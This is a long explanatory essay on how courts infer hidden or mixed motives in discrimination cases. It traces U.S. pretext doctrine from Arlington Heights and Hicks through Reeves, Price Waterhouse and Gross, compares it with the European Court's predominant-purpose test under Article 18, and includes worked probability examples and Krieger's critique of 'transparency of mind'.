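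A decision that follows a complaint may also stem from something else that happened in between. Brandon Holloway handled waste shipments for Procter & Gamble in Louisiana. In August 2022 the company found that he had charged about $215 in personal gas and food to his corporate card, and he says it told him that this did not warrant dismissal. He also says that he later complained of race discrimination, which the manager concerned denies. The company fired him on December 6. Escalating punishment after a complaint would ordinarily be suspicious, but in November an internal audit had reported that he failed to check a contractor's timesheets. It had also accused him of going around the purchasing department, a violation for which the company had disciplined him in 2020. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that he needed significant evidence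 besides timing, and that the audit undercut his theory. He had no useful comparators either. He believed that coworkers of other races got better treatment, but admitted that this belief rested on how he and other people felt, and he had not used discovery to check it.

Workers can also produce suspicious timing without any dishonesty. Someone who sees that her job is in danger has more reason to put an old grievance in writing, so some dismissals will closely follow a complaint whatever the employer thought of it.

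### Skipped steps and the order of events

Organizations adopt procedures partly to make sure they gather the facts before they decide. Officials who skip the fact-gathering step may have already decided what to do. Suppose the warehouse's rules require two written warnings before a dismissal for lateness, and the manager fires Ruth without giving her any. Her lateness may not have been his main reason for firing her.

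Powell listed this kind of evidence in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), which is still the main guide to proving that a government body acted on race. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 racially integrated townhouses for low- and moderate-income people in a Chicago suburb where the 1970 census had counted 27 Black people among about 64,000 residents. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses and refused to rezone it. Powell wrote that a decision's unequal effect on different races may be a starting point but is seldom enough, and that courts should also look at the historical background, the events that led to the decision, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said or wrote at the time. He also included substantive departures, where the factors officials usually consider important strongly favor the opposite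 decision.

Powell illustrated the sequence of events with a hypothetical. If the village had always allowed apartments on the site, and had suddenly restricted it to houses on learning that someone planned integrated housing there, he would have seen "a far different case". In fact, the village had zoned the land for houses since 1959. It had a settled policy of using apartment zoning as a buffer between houses and businesses. The site did not fit that policy, which the village had applied consistently. The village had also followed its usual procedure and held two extra hearings. The refusal to rezone fell more heavily on Black people, but the developer failed to prove a racial purpose.

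A skipped procedure can be weak evidence of pretext, because many organizations ignore parts of their own handbooks. If Ruth's manager never gives anyone written warnings, their absence in her case suggests only that he is careless. It is more useful to compare her treatment with what the organization usually does. In *Bray v. Marriott Hotels*, decided by the Third Circuit in 1997, a Black housekeeping manager had lost a promotion to a white woman. The majority gave her a trial, partly because of discrepancies in the hotel's account of how it had chosen. Alito, then an appeals judge, dissented. He expected that most rejected candidates could use discovery to find some minor procedural lapse, and that employers would then face trials for being unfair when they had not discriminated. His worry is reasonable when the lapse is trivial, but it has less force when the skipped step would have given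 the worker a chance to answer the accusation.

### Private records

People tend to be franker in notes they expect nobody else to read. Timothy Foster, a Black eighteen-year-old accused of killing an elderly white woman, went on trial in Georgia in 1987. The prosecutors struck all four Black people who had qualified for the jury and gave reasons unrelated to race. The trial judge accepted these reasons, and Foster received a death sentence. In 2006 he obtained the prosecution's file under the state's open records law.

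The law firm Faegre Drinker (2016) listed some of the contents of the prosecution's file. Someone had written "N" for "no" beside the name of every qualified Black juror and circled the answers about race on several questionnaires. A sheet headed "definite NO's" listed six people, the first five of them Black. A note about the Church of Christ read "NO. No Black Church".

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), Roberts compared these papers with what the prosecutor had told the trial judge. The prosecutor had called Marilyn Garrett, one of the four, "questionable" and said he struck her only after a late change in the jury pool. But her name was on the list of definite refusals. Georgia's lawyers said he had misspoken, but the Court rejected that explanation (UNC School of Government, 2016). The prosecutor also changed his reason for striking Eddie Hood. He first said he was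 mainly concerned about Hood's son, who was close to Foster's age, but later said the real problem was Hood's membership in the Church of Christ. Foster won, with only Thomas dissenting.

Georgia offered an innocent explanation for the file. *Batson* was only months old when jury selection began, and the state said that the prosecutors had kept track of Black jurors to defend themselves against possible accusations of discrimination. An organization that expects such an accusation does have a reason to record race. But the explanation fits the circled questionnaires better than it fits a list of definite refusals. It also came late, and Roberts wrote that it "reeks of afterthought" because the state had not offered it in the three decades since the trial.

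Thomas pointed out that nobody knew who had written many of the notes, or whether the prosecutor had relied on them. Roberts accepted that questions remained about some of the papers. The same difficulty arises whenever a damaging email comes from someone junior, who may have been guessing at the reasons of the people in charge. A clean file is also poor evidence of honesty, because careful people do not write down a motive they want to hide. Internal records can also take a long time to come out, and Foster waited nearly twenty years to see what was in the file.

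### The convincing mosaic

Almost any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a judge who considers them one at a time can dismiss them all. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that a stated reason is a pretext, or odds of one to four, and that each sign is twice as common among pretexts as among honest reasons. One sign then doubles the odds to one to two, a chance of 33%. A second raises the chance to 50%, a third to 67% and a fourth to 80%. The numbers are invented, but the way that several weak signs together can make a pretext likely does not depend on them.

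The calculation assumes that the signs arise independently, and often they don't. Suppose the warehouse appoints a new manager who is strict about attendance. He may treat Ruth more harshly than her predecessors, skip the warnings that the old manager used to give, and fire her soon after she complains about him. The change of manager would be an innocent explanation for most of these three signs. Similarly, the audit could explain both the timing of Holloway's dismissal and his harsher punishment. A judge should therefore ask whether the signs have a common cause before adding them together.

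Lawyers call a persuasive combination of signs a "convincing mosaic", a phrase from a 1994 opinion by Posner. The Eleventh Circuit's *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025) illustrates such a case. Ahmed Ismael, who came from Iraq, was a sheriff's deputy in Augusta, Georgia. He said that a lieutenant, Everette Jenkins, often called him a terrorist and joked about bombs. Jenkins admitted the terrorist remark and denied the rest, but the owner and the manager of a business where both men worked security supported Ismael's account. Ismael filed a complaint on September 20, 2021. Eight days later the sheriff fired him, officially for driving his patrol car to a neighboring county to ask about a job and then to interview for it.

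Ismael had driven there, so the stated reason had a basis in fact. But several things around it looked wrong:

- The sergeant who was investigating his complaint had emailed the other county that his disciplinary record was fine "thus far".
- Officers prepared the termination report before anyone interviewed him about the trips, contrary to the office's own procedures.
- The sheriff and the sergeant first insisted that he had been on duty when he used the car. The sergeant later testified that he was "probably" off duty.
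- Former colleagues swore that deputies often used patrol cars to pick up food, go to the gym or fetch their children, and that nobody punished them.
- A colonel said that an anonymous caller had told him about the first trip, but his phone records showed no such call.

The trial judge granted summary judgment to the sheriff's office, setting aside most of this evidence because it did not show that the stated reason was false. Tjoflat, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, held that the judge should have asked whether all the evidence together would let a reasonable jury find retaliation. Like Thomas in *Ames*, he reasoned that a worker can win at trial without disproving the employer's reason, so she should not have to disprove it to reach trial. He added that comparators who differ from a worker in material ways can still help her case, because a jury can decide how much weight they deserve.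 The court did not decide whether Ismael had enough evidence, and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the right standard.

This approach had already helped Lewis. After the full court rejected her comparators in 2019, a three-judge panel considered the rest of her evidence and held that it formed a convincing mosaic. The two men differed too much from her for their treatment to create a presumption in her favor, but it was still relevant.

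A defense lawyer writing on LexBlog doubted that the approach changes many results, arguing that evidence that cannot show the employer's reason was insincere will seldom show discrimination in some other way. The Eleventh Circuit conceded that it had no published opinion in which a worker had failed to show pretext and still reached trial, though it cited an unpublished one from 2023. The lawyer's prediction may well be right, but the post also treats a failure to show pretext as a failure to show but-for cause, which overlooks mixed motives.

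Courts differ over how far to accept the approach. The LexBlog post lists the Fourth, Seventh, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits as letting a worker reach trial without showing pretext, and the rest as refusing. That second group includes the Third Circuit, but *Fuentes* lets a worker reach trial either by discrediting the employer's reasons or with evidence that discrimination was more likely than not a cause. Bloomberg Law's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025) reported that the Second Circuit, which the post also counts as refusing, does not require proof of pretext when a worker alleges mixed motives. It described the Fifth Circuit's standard as especially strict.

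### The 2026 admissions case

The Supreme Court is now considering whether courts should require one kind of evidence before looking at the others. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the school district hired consultants about a decade ago and then changed its admissions rules to take account of poverty at applicants' schools. The share of Asian American students then fell. Under later rules, students enter a lottery if they score well enough on standardized tests, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. A group of parents says the district designed the rules to admit more Black and Latino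 students at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls its plan a "colorblind lottery".

The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students' share of admissions was at least as large as their share of applicants. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and Virginia, relied on its earlier ruling about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. When that school changed its rules, Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%, which was still above their share of applicants, about 49%. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Thomas Jefferson case in 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and cited *Arlington Heights*. Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County* recounts his complaint that the Fourth Circuit's ruling permits deliberate discrimination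 "so long as it is not too severe".

The justices will decide only whether people who challenge a neutral-looking admissions policy must show that their racial group received a smaller share of the places than its share of the applicants. Appeals courts disagree about this. If the justices require that showing, a suit can fail before a judge considers the sequence of events, the departures from procedure or the officials' emails. The parents' lawyers argue that a government could then set a racial target, meet it, and avoid any inquiry into its intent. If the justices don't require it, the effect on the group becomes one piece of evidence among several, which is closer to how Powell described it in 1977. That would also match the treatment of employers in *Furnco*, where Rehnquist considered a balanced workforce relevant but not conclusive.

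A threshold based on the applicant pool does not separate innocent policies from the others, because officials who want to reduce one group's share of admissions can stop when it reaches the group's share of applicants. There is still a reason to require some group-wide harm. Many policies that help poor students will change a school's racial makeup, and officials usually know this when they adopt them. Without some threshold, opponents of almost any such policy could demand discovery into the officials' motives.

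The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the school board's on January 19, 2027, so the Court will probably rule by the summer. If the parents win, their suit can continue, but they will still have to prove that the district acted because of race.

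## What a false or partial reason proves

If jurors weigh the signs of pretext and stop believing that Ruth's manager fired her for being late, they still don't know his real reason. Title VII makes the warehouse liable only if he acted because of her sex. The U.S. Supreme Court has decided two main cases on when jurors may infer discrimination from their disbelief. The Court has had more trouble with partial reasons, as when a manager fires someone both because she was late and because she is a woman.

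### A crusade without a proven motive

Melvin Hicks, a Black man, was a shift commander at St. Mary's Honor Center, a halfway house run by Missouri's prison department. His record was satisfactory until January 1984, when the department put new managers above him. They soon suspended him because his subordinates had broken rules, reprimanded him for poorly investigating a fight between inmates, and demoted him because his subordinates had not logged their use of a vehicle. In June they fired him for threatening his new supervisor during an argument.

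The judge, who tried the case without a jury, did not believe these were the real reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor the managers had punished for his subordinates' violations. They had overlooked equally serious or worse violations by his colleagues, and the new supervisor had staged the argument to provoke a threat. Yet the judge ruled against Hicks. Two Black people sat on the board that recommended disciplining him, the managers had not punished the Black subordinates who broke the rules, and the number of Black employees had stayed the same. The judge thought Hicks had proved a "crusade to terminate him" but not that the crusade was racial rather than personal.

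The appeals court held that Hicks was entitled to win once he had discredited every reason his employer gave. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Hicks*. Scalia wrote that disbelief of the employer's reasons, together with the prima facie case, permits a finding of discrimination but does not compel one. He added that "Title VII is not a cause of action for perjury" and that an employer that lies about how long someone worked there does not owe discrimination damages for the lie.

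Scalia supported this with a hypothetical. Members of a minority group hold 40% of a company's jobs, though they make up only 10% of the local labor market. A hiring officer who belongs to the group rejects a minimally qualified applicant from the same group and keeps looking. The applicant sues, and before the trial the company fires the officer, so it may have to rely on a resentful former employee to explain the rejection. If jurors disbelieved that explanation, the rule Hicks wanted would require them to find racial discrimination, even though most of the other evidence pointed against it.

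Souter, dissenting, objected that a worker could now lose because of a reason the employer had never given. St. Mary's had not said that the supervisor disliked Hicks; the trial judge had arrived at that explanation himself. Powell's opinion in *Burdine* had given the worker a definite claim to attack, but Souter thought a careful worker would now have to disprove every lawful motive a judge might find in the evidence. He also thought the ruling rewarded lying, because an employer that invents a reason may still win if the judge thinks of a better one, while an employer that doesn't answer a prima facie case loses. Scalia replied that other rules of procedure also favor a dishonest answer over none, since a defendant who ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

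Scalia was right that disbelieving the employer's stated reason does not by itself show what the real motive was. But Souter's point about fairness is compatible with this. The employer usually knows why it acted, so a court could reasonably rule against an employer that hides its reason, even if some of the employers who then lost had not discriminated. That would penalize concealment, though, and Title VII has no such penalty. Souter ended his dissent by refusing to shape the law around employers "too ashamed to be honest in court". Hicks lost again when the case went back to the lower courts.

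### When disbelief is enough

Souter had also noticed that two passages in the majority opinion seemed to conflict. One allowed a judge or jury to infer discrimination from the prima facie case and their disbelief of the employer's reason, without further evidence. The other said that it was "not enough" to disbelieve the employer. Some appeals courts adopted the stricter reading, which lawyers call "pretext plus", and required the worker to provide more evidence of discrimination. Fuller (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts "Pretext Only" Approach*, named the Fourth Circuit as one of them.

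The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). Roger Reeves, who was 57, supervised workers at a Mississippi factory and recorded their attendance. Powe Chesnut, the director of manufacturing and husband of the company's president, ordered an audit of the attendance records. He and other officials then recommended firing Reeves and his manager for errors in the records. Reeves sued under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. At trial he offered evidence that he had kept the records properly. He explained that the time clock often failed to read workers' cards, so on those mornings he checked who was at their workstations and wrote it down. He also testified that Chesnut had told him he was too old to do the job. The jury found for Reeves.

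The Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict. It accepted that jurors might have had good reason to disbelieve the company about the records, but it found too little evidence that age was the motive. Chesnut had not made his remarks about age in connection with the firing. Two of the officials who recommended the firing were over 50, and the company had accused a supervisor in his thirties of the same errors.

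Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, reinstated the verdict. She gave two reasons why disbelieving the employer's explanation can support a finding of discrimination. People who lie about something important are often hiding something, so jurors may treat the lie as evidence of a discriminatory purpose. And once jurors reject that explanation, discrimination may be the most likely one left, because the employer was in the best position to say why it acted. The second argument extends Rehnquist's reasoning in *Furnco* about employers who give no explanation.

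O'Connor also described, in a passage the Eleventh Circuit has quoted in full, two situations in which a judge should still rule for the employer. In the first, the evidence conclusively reveals some other reason that was not discriminatory. Ruth would lose on this ground if emails proved that her manager had fired her to give his nephew the job. In the second, the worker has raised only a weak doubt about the stated reason, and abundant, uncontradicted evidence shows that nobody discriminated. Showing that she was late eight times instead of nine would probably not be enough for Ruth if the manager had hired her himself a few months earlier, filled most of the shift with women and replaced her with another woman.

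Between these extremes, the jury decides. Two juries could hear the same evidence, disbelieve the manager and reach opposite verdicts about discrimination, and an appeals court could properly uphold both.

### Lies that hide something else

How much a lie proves depends on how often organizations lie for reasons other than the suspected one. In *Fisher v. Vassar College*, decided between *Hicks* and *Reeves*, a biologist sued Vassar after it refused her tenure. The trial judge found discrimination and awarded her $626,872 and a post as associate professor, but the Second Circuit ruled for the college. Wiggin and Dana's *Employment Discrimination Proving Discrimination in the 2d Circuit Just Got Harder*, a law firm's summary, reports that the appeals judges asked what the false explanation was a pretext for. They observed that people may lie to hide reasons that are lawful but petty, such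 as traded favors, office politics, envy, nepotism or spite. They wrote, "Discrimination does not lurk behind every inaccurate statement." *Reeves* later made clear that a worker does not always need extra evidence, but the observation about why people lie is still sound.

Some false reasons are tactful. An interviewer who found a candidate tiresome may tell her that the job went to someone with more experience. Others come from a fear of being sued. A company that suspects its bookkeeper of theft but cannot prove it may write "reorganization" in the dismissal letter, because an accusation of theft could lead to a defamation suit. An employer who fears liability may also be hiding an illegal reason other than the one alleged. If Ruth's manager fired her for telling a safety inspector about a blocked fire exit, "lateness" might conceal unlawful retaliation rather than sex discrimination.

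A manager may lie in a dismissal letter out of tact, but tact is a less likely reason for lying in testimony. Once Ruth has sued, a manager who fired her to make room for his nephew has a strong incentive to say so, because nepotism is a defense to a charge of sex discrimination. If her manager still says he fired her for being late, and the jurors don't believe him, it is more likely that he would lose the case by telling the truth. But a manager who told a harmless lie in the letter may also repeat it under oath, which weakens the inference. Jurors are suspicious of changed explanations, so he may fear that the truth would look like a second lie.

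### A worked example

Jurors can also reject a stated reason without concluding that anyone lied, because people sometimes misreport their own reasons sincerely. An example with illustrative numbers shows how one piece of evidence affects the different possibilities. Suppose an observer hears an organization's reason for a decision and, before looking at the evidence, assigns a probability of 0.5 that the reason was operative, 0.3 that it is a rationalization, and 0.2 that it is a knowing cover for something else. The organization then materially changes its explanation. Honest organizations sometimes do this, so the observer puts the chance of a change at 0.2 if the reason was operative, 0.4 if it is a rationalization, and 0.7 if it is a knowing cover.

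To update the starting probabilities, the observer multiplies each one by the corresponding chance of a changed explanation, then divides each product by 0.36, the sum of the three products.

| What the stated reason is | Before the evidence | Chance of a changed explanation | Product | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operative reason | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| A rationalization | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
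| A knowing cover | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The probability that the organization acted for a reason other than the one it stated has risen from 50% to about 72%. A knowing cover for the real reason is now the most likely of the three possibilities, but its probability is 39%, still below 50%. By the ordinary civil standard of proof, the observer could conclude that the organization acted for some other reason, but not that it lied.

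The distinction affects the two arguments in *Reeves* differently. The argument that liars have something to hide works only if the employer knew its explanation was false. The argument from elimination also works when the employer was sincere, since a mistaken explanation still leaves the decision unexplained. But 39% is not the probability of discrimination either, because some deliberate lies hide nepotism and some sincere rationalizations hide bias.

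Different starting figures would change the answer. A more trusting observer, who began with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, would end with 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24 and still think the stated reason more likely than either alternative. More evidence can change the answer just as much. If the first observer found another sign, independent of the changed explanation and with the same chances of appearing, the probability of a knowing cover would rise to 59%. A private message in which the decision-maker mentions a different reason would raise it more, because someone who believes his own rationalization is unlikely to write one.

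### When the stated reason is only part of the truth

An organization may give one real reason for a decision and leave out another. This is not always deceptive, and courts allow even government agencies some unstated reasons. Because the stated reason is real, a judge won't find evidence that it was false. The judge instead has to decide how much the unstated reason must have contributed for the decision to be unlawful.

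In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a public school board near Cincinnati stated both of its reasons in a letter to Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher whose contract it had decided not to renew. The board told him he had shown a lack of tact and gave two examples. He had telephoned a radio station about the principal's memo on how teachers should dress, and he had made obscene gestures to students in the cafeteria. The Constitution's guarantee of free speech protected the phone call but not the gestures. The trial judge ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a substantial part in its decision.

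Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought this went too far, because a teacher who was about to lose his job for good reasons could save it by making a controversial phone call just before the board met. He therefore divided the proof into two parts. The teacher first has to prove that his protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board can then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Powell put the same rule in a footnote to *Arlington Heights*, which the Court decided the same day. When Doyle's case went back, the judge found that the board would have dropped him anyway.

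The Court brought a similar rule into Title VII in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was the only woman among the 88 candidates the accounting firm Price Waterhouse considered for partnership in 1982. She had helped win a large government contract. Partners, including some who supported her, complained that she was harsh with staff, which was a lawful reason to hesitate. But one partner suggested she take a course at charm school, and another advised her to dress more femininely and wear jewelry. The firm put off her candidacy and then declined to propose her again.

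In *Price Waterhouse v. Ann B. Hopkins*, six justices agreed that the burden of persuasion could shift to the firm, which would then have to prove that it would have made the same decision if Hopkins had been a man. They disagreed about what should shift it. Four thought it enough that her sex had played a motivating part. O'Connor (1989), writing only for herself, wanted direct evidence that the decision-makers had relied substantially on her sex. Many lower courts followed O'Connor.

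Under either version, an employer that had let sex influence its decision could avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made a motivating factor enough for liability. Proving the same decision now only limits what the worker can get. A judge may declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop discriminating and make it pay the worker's legal fees, but may not award damages or give the worker the job. In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), the Supreme Court held that circumstantial evidence is enough to prove a motivating factor under the amended statute.

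Workers have to prove more under the age discrimination statute than under Title VII. Jack Gross was 54 when his employer, the insurance company FBL, reassigned him in 2003 and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had once supervised. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had played a part in the decision, unless FBL proved that it would have reassigned him anyway. The jury found for him, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because he had not offered the direct evidence that O'Connor's opinion required. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling by five votes to four and held that a judge may never give such an instruction under the age statute. Thomas wrote that the statute forbids decisions made "because of" age, so the worker must prove that age was the but-for cause, and the burden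 of proving this never shifts to the employer. Congress had amended both statutes in 1991 but added the motivating-factor rule only to Title VII. The dissenters pointed out that Title VII had also contained the words "because of" when the Court decided *Price Waterhouse*.

A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause, or even the most important one. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch gave the example of a car accident that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The accident would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause.

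What Ruth has to prove therefore depends on which improper motive she alleges. If she says the manager wanted fewer women on the shift, she needs to prove only that her sex was a motivating factor. If she says he wanted younger workers, she has to prove that he would have kept her had she been younger. The same but-for test applies if she says he was punishing her for complaining about discrimination, because the Court extended it to retaliation under Title VII in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). The difference comes from the wording of the statutes and from which of them Congress amended, not from how people mix their motives.

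### The main purpose

European human rights judges have directly compared the strength of a government's motives when applying Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The article forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. It targets misuse of power, such as jailing an opponent on a criminal charge to silence him.

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Ivane Merabishvili had been Georgia's interior minister and, briefly, its prime minister. After his party lost power in October 2012, it became the main opposition and he became its secretary general. In May 2013 prosecutors charged him with offenses that included using public money to pay campaign workers through a fake jobs program, and a judge ordered him held until trial. Merabishvili said the authorities wanted to remove him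 from politics. He also said that in December guards secretly took him from his cell at night to see the chief prosecutor, and that the prosecutor offered to release him in return for information about the death of a former prime minister, Zurab Zhvania, and the bank accounts of the former president, Mikheil Saakashvili.

The court accepted that the authorities had reasonable grounds to suspect him when they arrested him. That did not settle the complaint under Article 18, because a lawful purpose can be present and still be a cover for another. The judges held that officials violate the article only when some other advantage is their "overriding focus", not when they really act for a permitted purpose while also hoping for that advantage. If any improper purpose were enough, the judges reasoned, a government that pleaded two aims would violate the article every time the court accepted one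 and rejected the other.

The judges did not find that the detention was chiefly meant to keep Merabishvili out of politics. Courts had often refused to jail officials of his party, and had released his co-accused on bail. But the judges believed his account of the night meeting, which he had told consistently and in detail. Two witnesses also said they had heard a prison official describe taking part in it. The government said the prison's camera recordings were automatically erased after 24 hours, but the former deputy minister who reformed the system said prisons kept them for a month. The judges treated the missing footage as evidence against the government, which alone had access to it.

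The court then decided that the main purpose of Merabishvili's detention had changed. At first the authorities held him to investigate crimes, but by December the grounds for holding him had weakened and their main purpose was to get information from him. An initially honest purpose could therefore become a cover without a new formal decision.

The vote was nine to eight, and three of the nine rejected the predominant-purpose test itself. They thought an intention to misuse power for political ends was abusive even when there were grounds to suspect a crime. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, described the test as an "entirely new standard". The test is hard to apply purely as a test of motive because judges deciding which purpose predominated must consider how reprehensible the hidden one was. How bad a motive was doesn't show how much it influenced the decision.

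According to its *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights still considers whether there was a hidden purpose, whether there was also a permitted one, and which was predominant. The court sometimes assumes the permitted purpose for the sake of argument, which allows it to avoid a long dispute about whether the official reason played any part. In *Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022), it had already found the measures against a Polish judge unlawful, but it assumed that the government had the legitimate aim it claimed and still found that the hidden purpose predominated.

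### One firing under each test

Suppose discovery in Ruth's case turns up a message the manager sent to the personnel office the evening before he fired her. He wrote that she had been late nine times and that women never last through the December rush anyway. The jurors conclude that both thoughts influenced him and that her lateness mattered more. They cannot decide whether he would also have fired a man who was late nine times. Two men with worse records kept their jobs, but the warehouse tightened its rules after their worst months.

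Under the rule in *Mt. Healthy* and *Price Waterhouse*, Ruth wins, because the warehouse has to prove that it would have fired her anyway and has not done so. She also wins under the 1991 amendment, and can recover damages. Under the rule in *Gross* she loses on the same evidence, because it is now her job to prove that the manager would have kept a man. Under the European test she loses because lateness was his main reason. (The European Court of Human Rights would not hear a suit against a warehouse, and it normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but its way of comparing motives can be applied to her case.)

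The results change if the jurors can answer the question about the man, or if they think her sex was the manager's main reason.

| What the jurors find | *Mt. Healthy* and *Price Waterhouse* | 1991 amendment | *Gross* | Predominant purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness was the main reason; unclear whether he would have fired a man | Ruth wins | Ruth wins, with damages | Ruth loses | Ruth loses |
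| Lateness was the main reason; he would have kept a man | Ruth wins | Ruth wins, with damages | Ruth wins | Ruth loses |
| Lateness was the main reason; he would have fired a man too | Ruth loses | Ruth wins, without damages or her job | Ruth loses | Ruth loses |
| Her sex was the main reason; he would have fired a man too | Ruth loses | Ruth wins, without damages or her job | Ruth loses | Ruth wins |

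If Ruth's sex was a lesser reason for firing her, but the manager would not have fired an equally late man, she wins under every American test and loses under the European one. If her sex was the main reason, but the manager would have fired an equally late man too, she wins under the European test and gets at most a limited remedy under the American ones. The American results make sense if a suit is meant to compensate her for losing the job, since she would have lost it anyway. The European test makes more sense when the complaint is that someone abused a power, because it is still an abuse even if an honest official would have done the same thing.

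The tests also require different evidence. Other workers' attendance records can help show what the manager would have done about a man who was late nine times. Evidence of which of the manager's two reasons weighed more is much harder to find, and the manager himself may not know.

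## Sincere but wrong reasons, and whose mind counts in an organization

Pretext law usually protects a manager who misunderstands his own motives, because judges ask whether the employer believed the reason it gave. Federal appeals courts disagree about how well founded that belief has to be.

### Honest belief and reasonable grounds

Kathleen Kariotis, an executive assistant at the truck maker Navistar, went on disability leave in March 1995 for a knee replacement. She needed two more procedures, and her doctor kept extending the leave. Her managers became suspicious and hired investigators, who filmed her in June walking, driving and pushing a shopping cart. On June 30 the human resources manager, William Vlcek, met with her but did not mention the film. She told him she could now do things she could not do "before". She says she meant before her surgery in March. Vlcek thought she meant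 before her latest procedure, two days earlier, and because the film showed her walking well before that, he concluded she was lying. A colleague suggested showing the film to her doctor, but Vlcek thought it needed no explanation. He fired her on July 6 for disability fraud. She was about 57, and Navistar eventually replaced her with a woman of 32.

In the Seventh Circuit's *Kariotis v. Navistar International Transportation Corporation* (1997), Judge Manion conceded that the investigation "hardly looks world-class" and that the decision was arguably wrong. Kariotis still lost her claims of age and disability discrimination. Manion wrote that a worker loses if the company honestly believed its reasons, even if those reasons were "foolish or trivial or baseless". Navistar's carelessness would have helped her only if she had shown that the company took more care with younger employees or with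 people who were not on leave. The court did revive her claim about continued health insurance. An employer may refuse that coverage to someone it fires for gross misconduct, so this claim depended on whether she had actually committed fraud, regardless of what Vlcek believed.

The Sixth Circuit requires more of employers. *Smith v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998) concerned James Smith, an electrician at a Chrysler plant who had a sleep disorder resembling narcolepsy. On one company form he denied ever having had unusual tiredness, and on another he denied ever having had narcolepsy. After his doctor asked Chrysler to move him to the day shift, a plant superintendent, Valerie Michael, went through his file and fired him for lying on both forms. The judges refused to credit beliefs that rested on "ignorance and mythology". They held that an employer must show it reasonably relied on particular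 facts it had at the time. Its investigation may be imperfect, but its decision has to be "reasonably informed and considered".

Michael met this standard on the narcolepsy answer. She had letters from Smith's doctor about treating him for a sleep disorder, one of which called it narcolepsy, and a company doctor's note that Smith had described himself as narcoleptic. She did not meet it on the tiredness answer, because she had only assumed that narcoleptics are unusually tired. Chrysler pointed to a clinic questionnaire in which Smith had written about fighting sleep at the wheel, but Michael had not seen it when she fired him, so the judges treated it as hindsight. Smith lost anyway, because one well-founded reason was enough. The third judge thought both of Michael's beliefs were reasonable, which suggests that the stricter rule depends a lot on what a judge regards as common knowledge.

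The judges in *Smith* relied partly on the purpose of the disability statute, which Congress passed to combat stereotypes. The court has since applied the stricter rule outside disability cases. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Clarifies Honest Belief Standard* describes how the court revived Johnnie Brooks's age discrimination claim under what it calls a "modified honest belief approach".

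Neither version helps Ruth much if her manager has deceived himself. Under the Seventh Circuit's rule he wins because he sincerely believes he fired her for being late. He probably wins under the Sixth Circuit's rule too, since he had accurate time-clock records in front of him. That stricter rule works against managers who believe things without evidence, but not against a manager who paid attention to the evidence only because the employee was a woman.

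### Krieger's objection and Wax's reply

Linda Krieger had practiced discrimination law for more than a decade when a case like Ruth's made her doubt the whole approach. Her client was a Salvadoran worker at a box factory in California who had lost a promotion and then his job. The plant manager said the man had been late too often and had broken safety rules. When Krieger asked about time records showing that two white employees had been late as often, the manager lost his temper and said he had hardly noticed that her client was Mexican. Krieger wrote that to win, she would have to prove that the manager was "a racist and a liar".

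Krieger argued in *The Content of Our Categories* (1995) that pretext law assumes "transparency of mind", meaning that people can accurately identify why they make their decisions. She disputed this, drawing on research in cognitive psychology to argue that a worker's race or sex can affect what a manager notices, how he explains it and what he remembers months later. When he decides whom to fire, he may apply a fair rule to a distorted memory of events. Questioning him about the decision will not reveal the distortion, even if he answers truthfully.

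The mixed-motives cases did not solve this problem. Four justices in *Price Waterhouse* described a motivating reason as one the employer would give if it were asked at the moment of decision and answered truthfully. Krieger objected that this confuses cause with intention. Title VII forbids decisions made "because of" race or sex, and a judge could read those words to cover any decision in which race or sex made a difference. She noted that courts had already accepted unconscious stereotyping as a form of age discrimination, under a statute with the same wording.

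In her view, the existing approach fails in two ways. Judges may find no discrimination because they conclude that nobody lied, or they may label a well-meaning manager a bigot because they can see that bias affected his decision. She proposed abolishing the pretext test and asking only whether the worker's race or sex was a motivating factor, in a broader sense than the justices had used. Remedies would differ depending on whether the employer had discriminated willfully.

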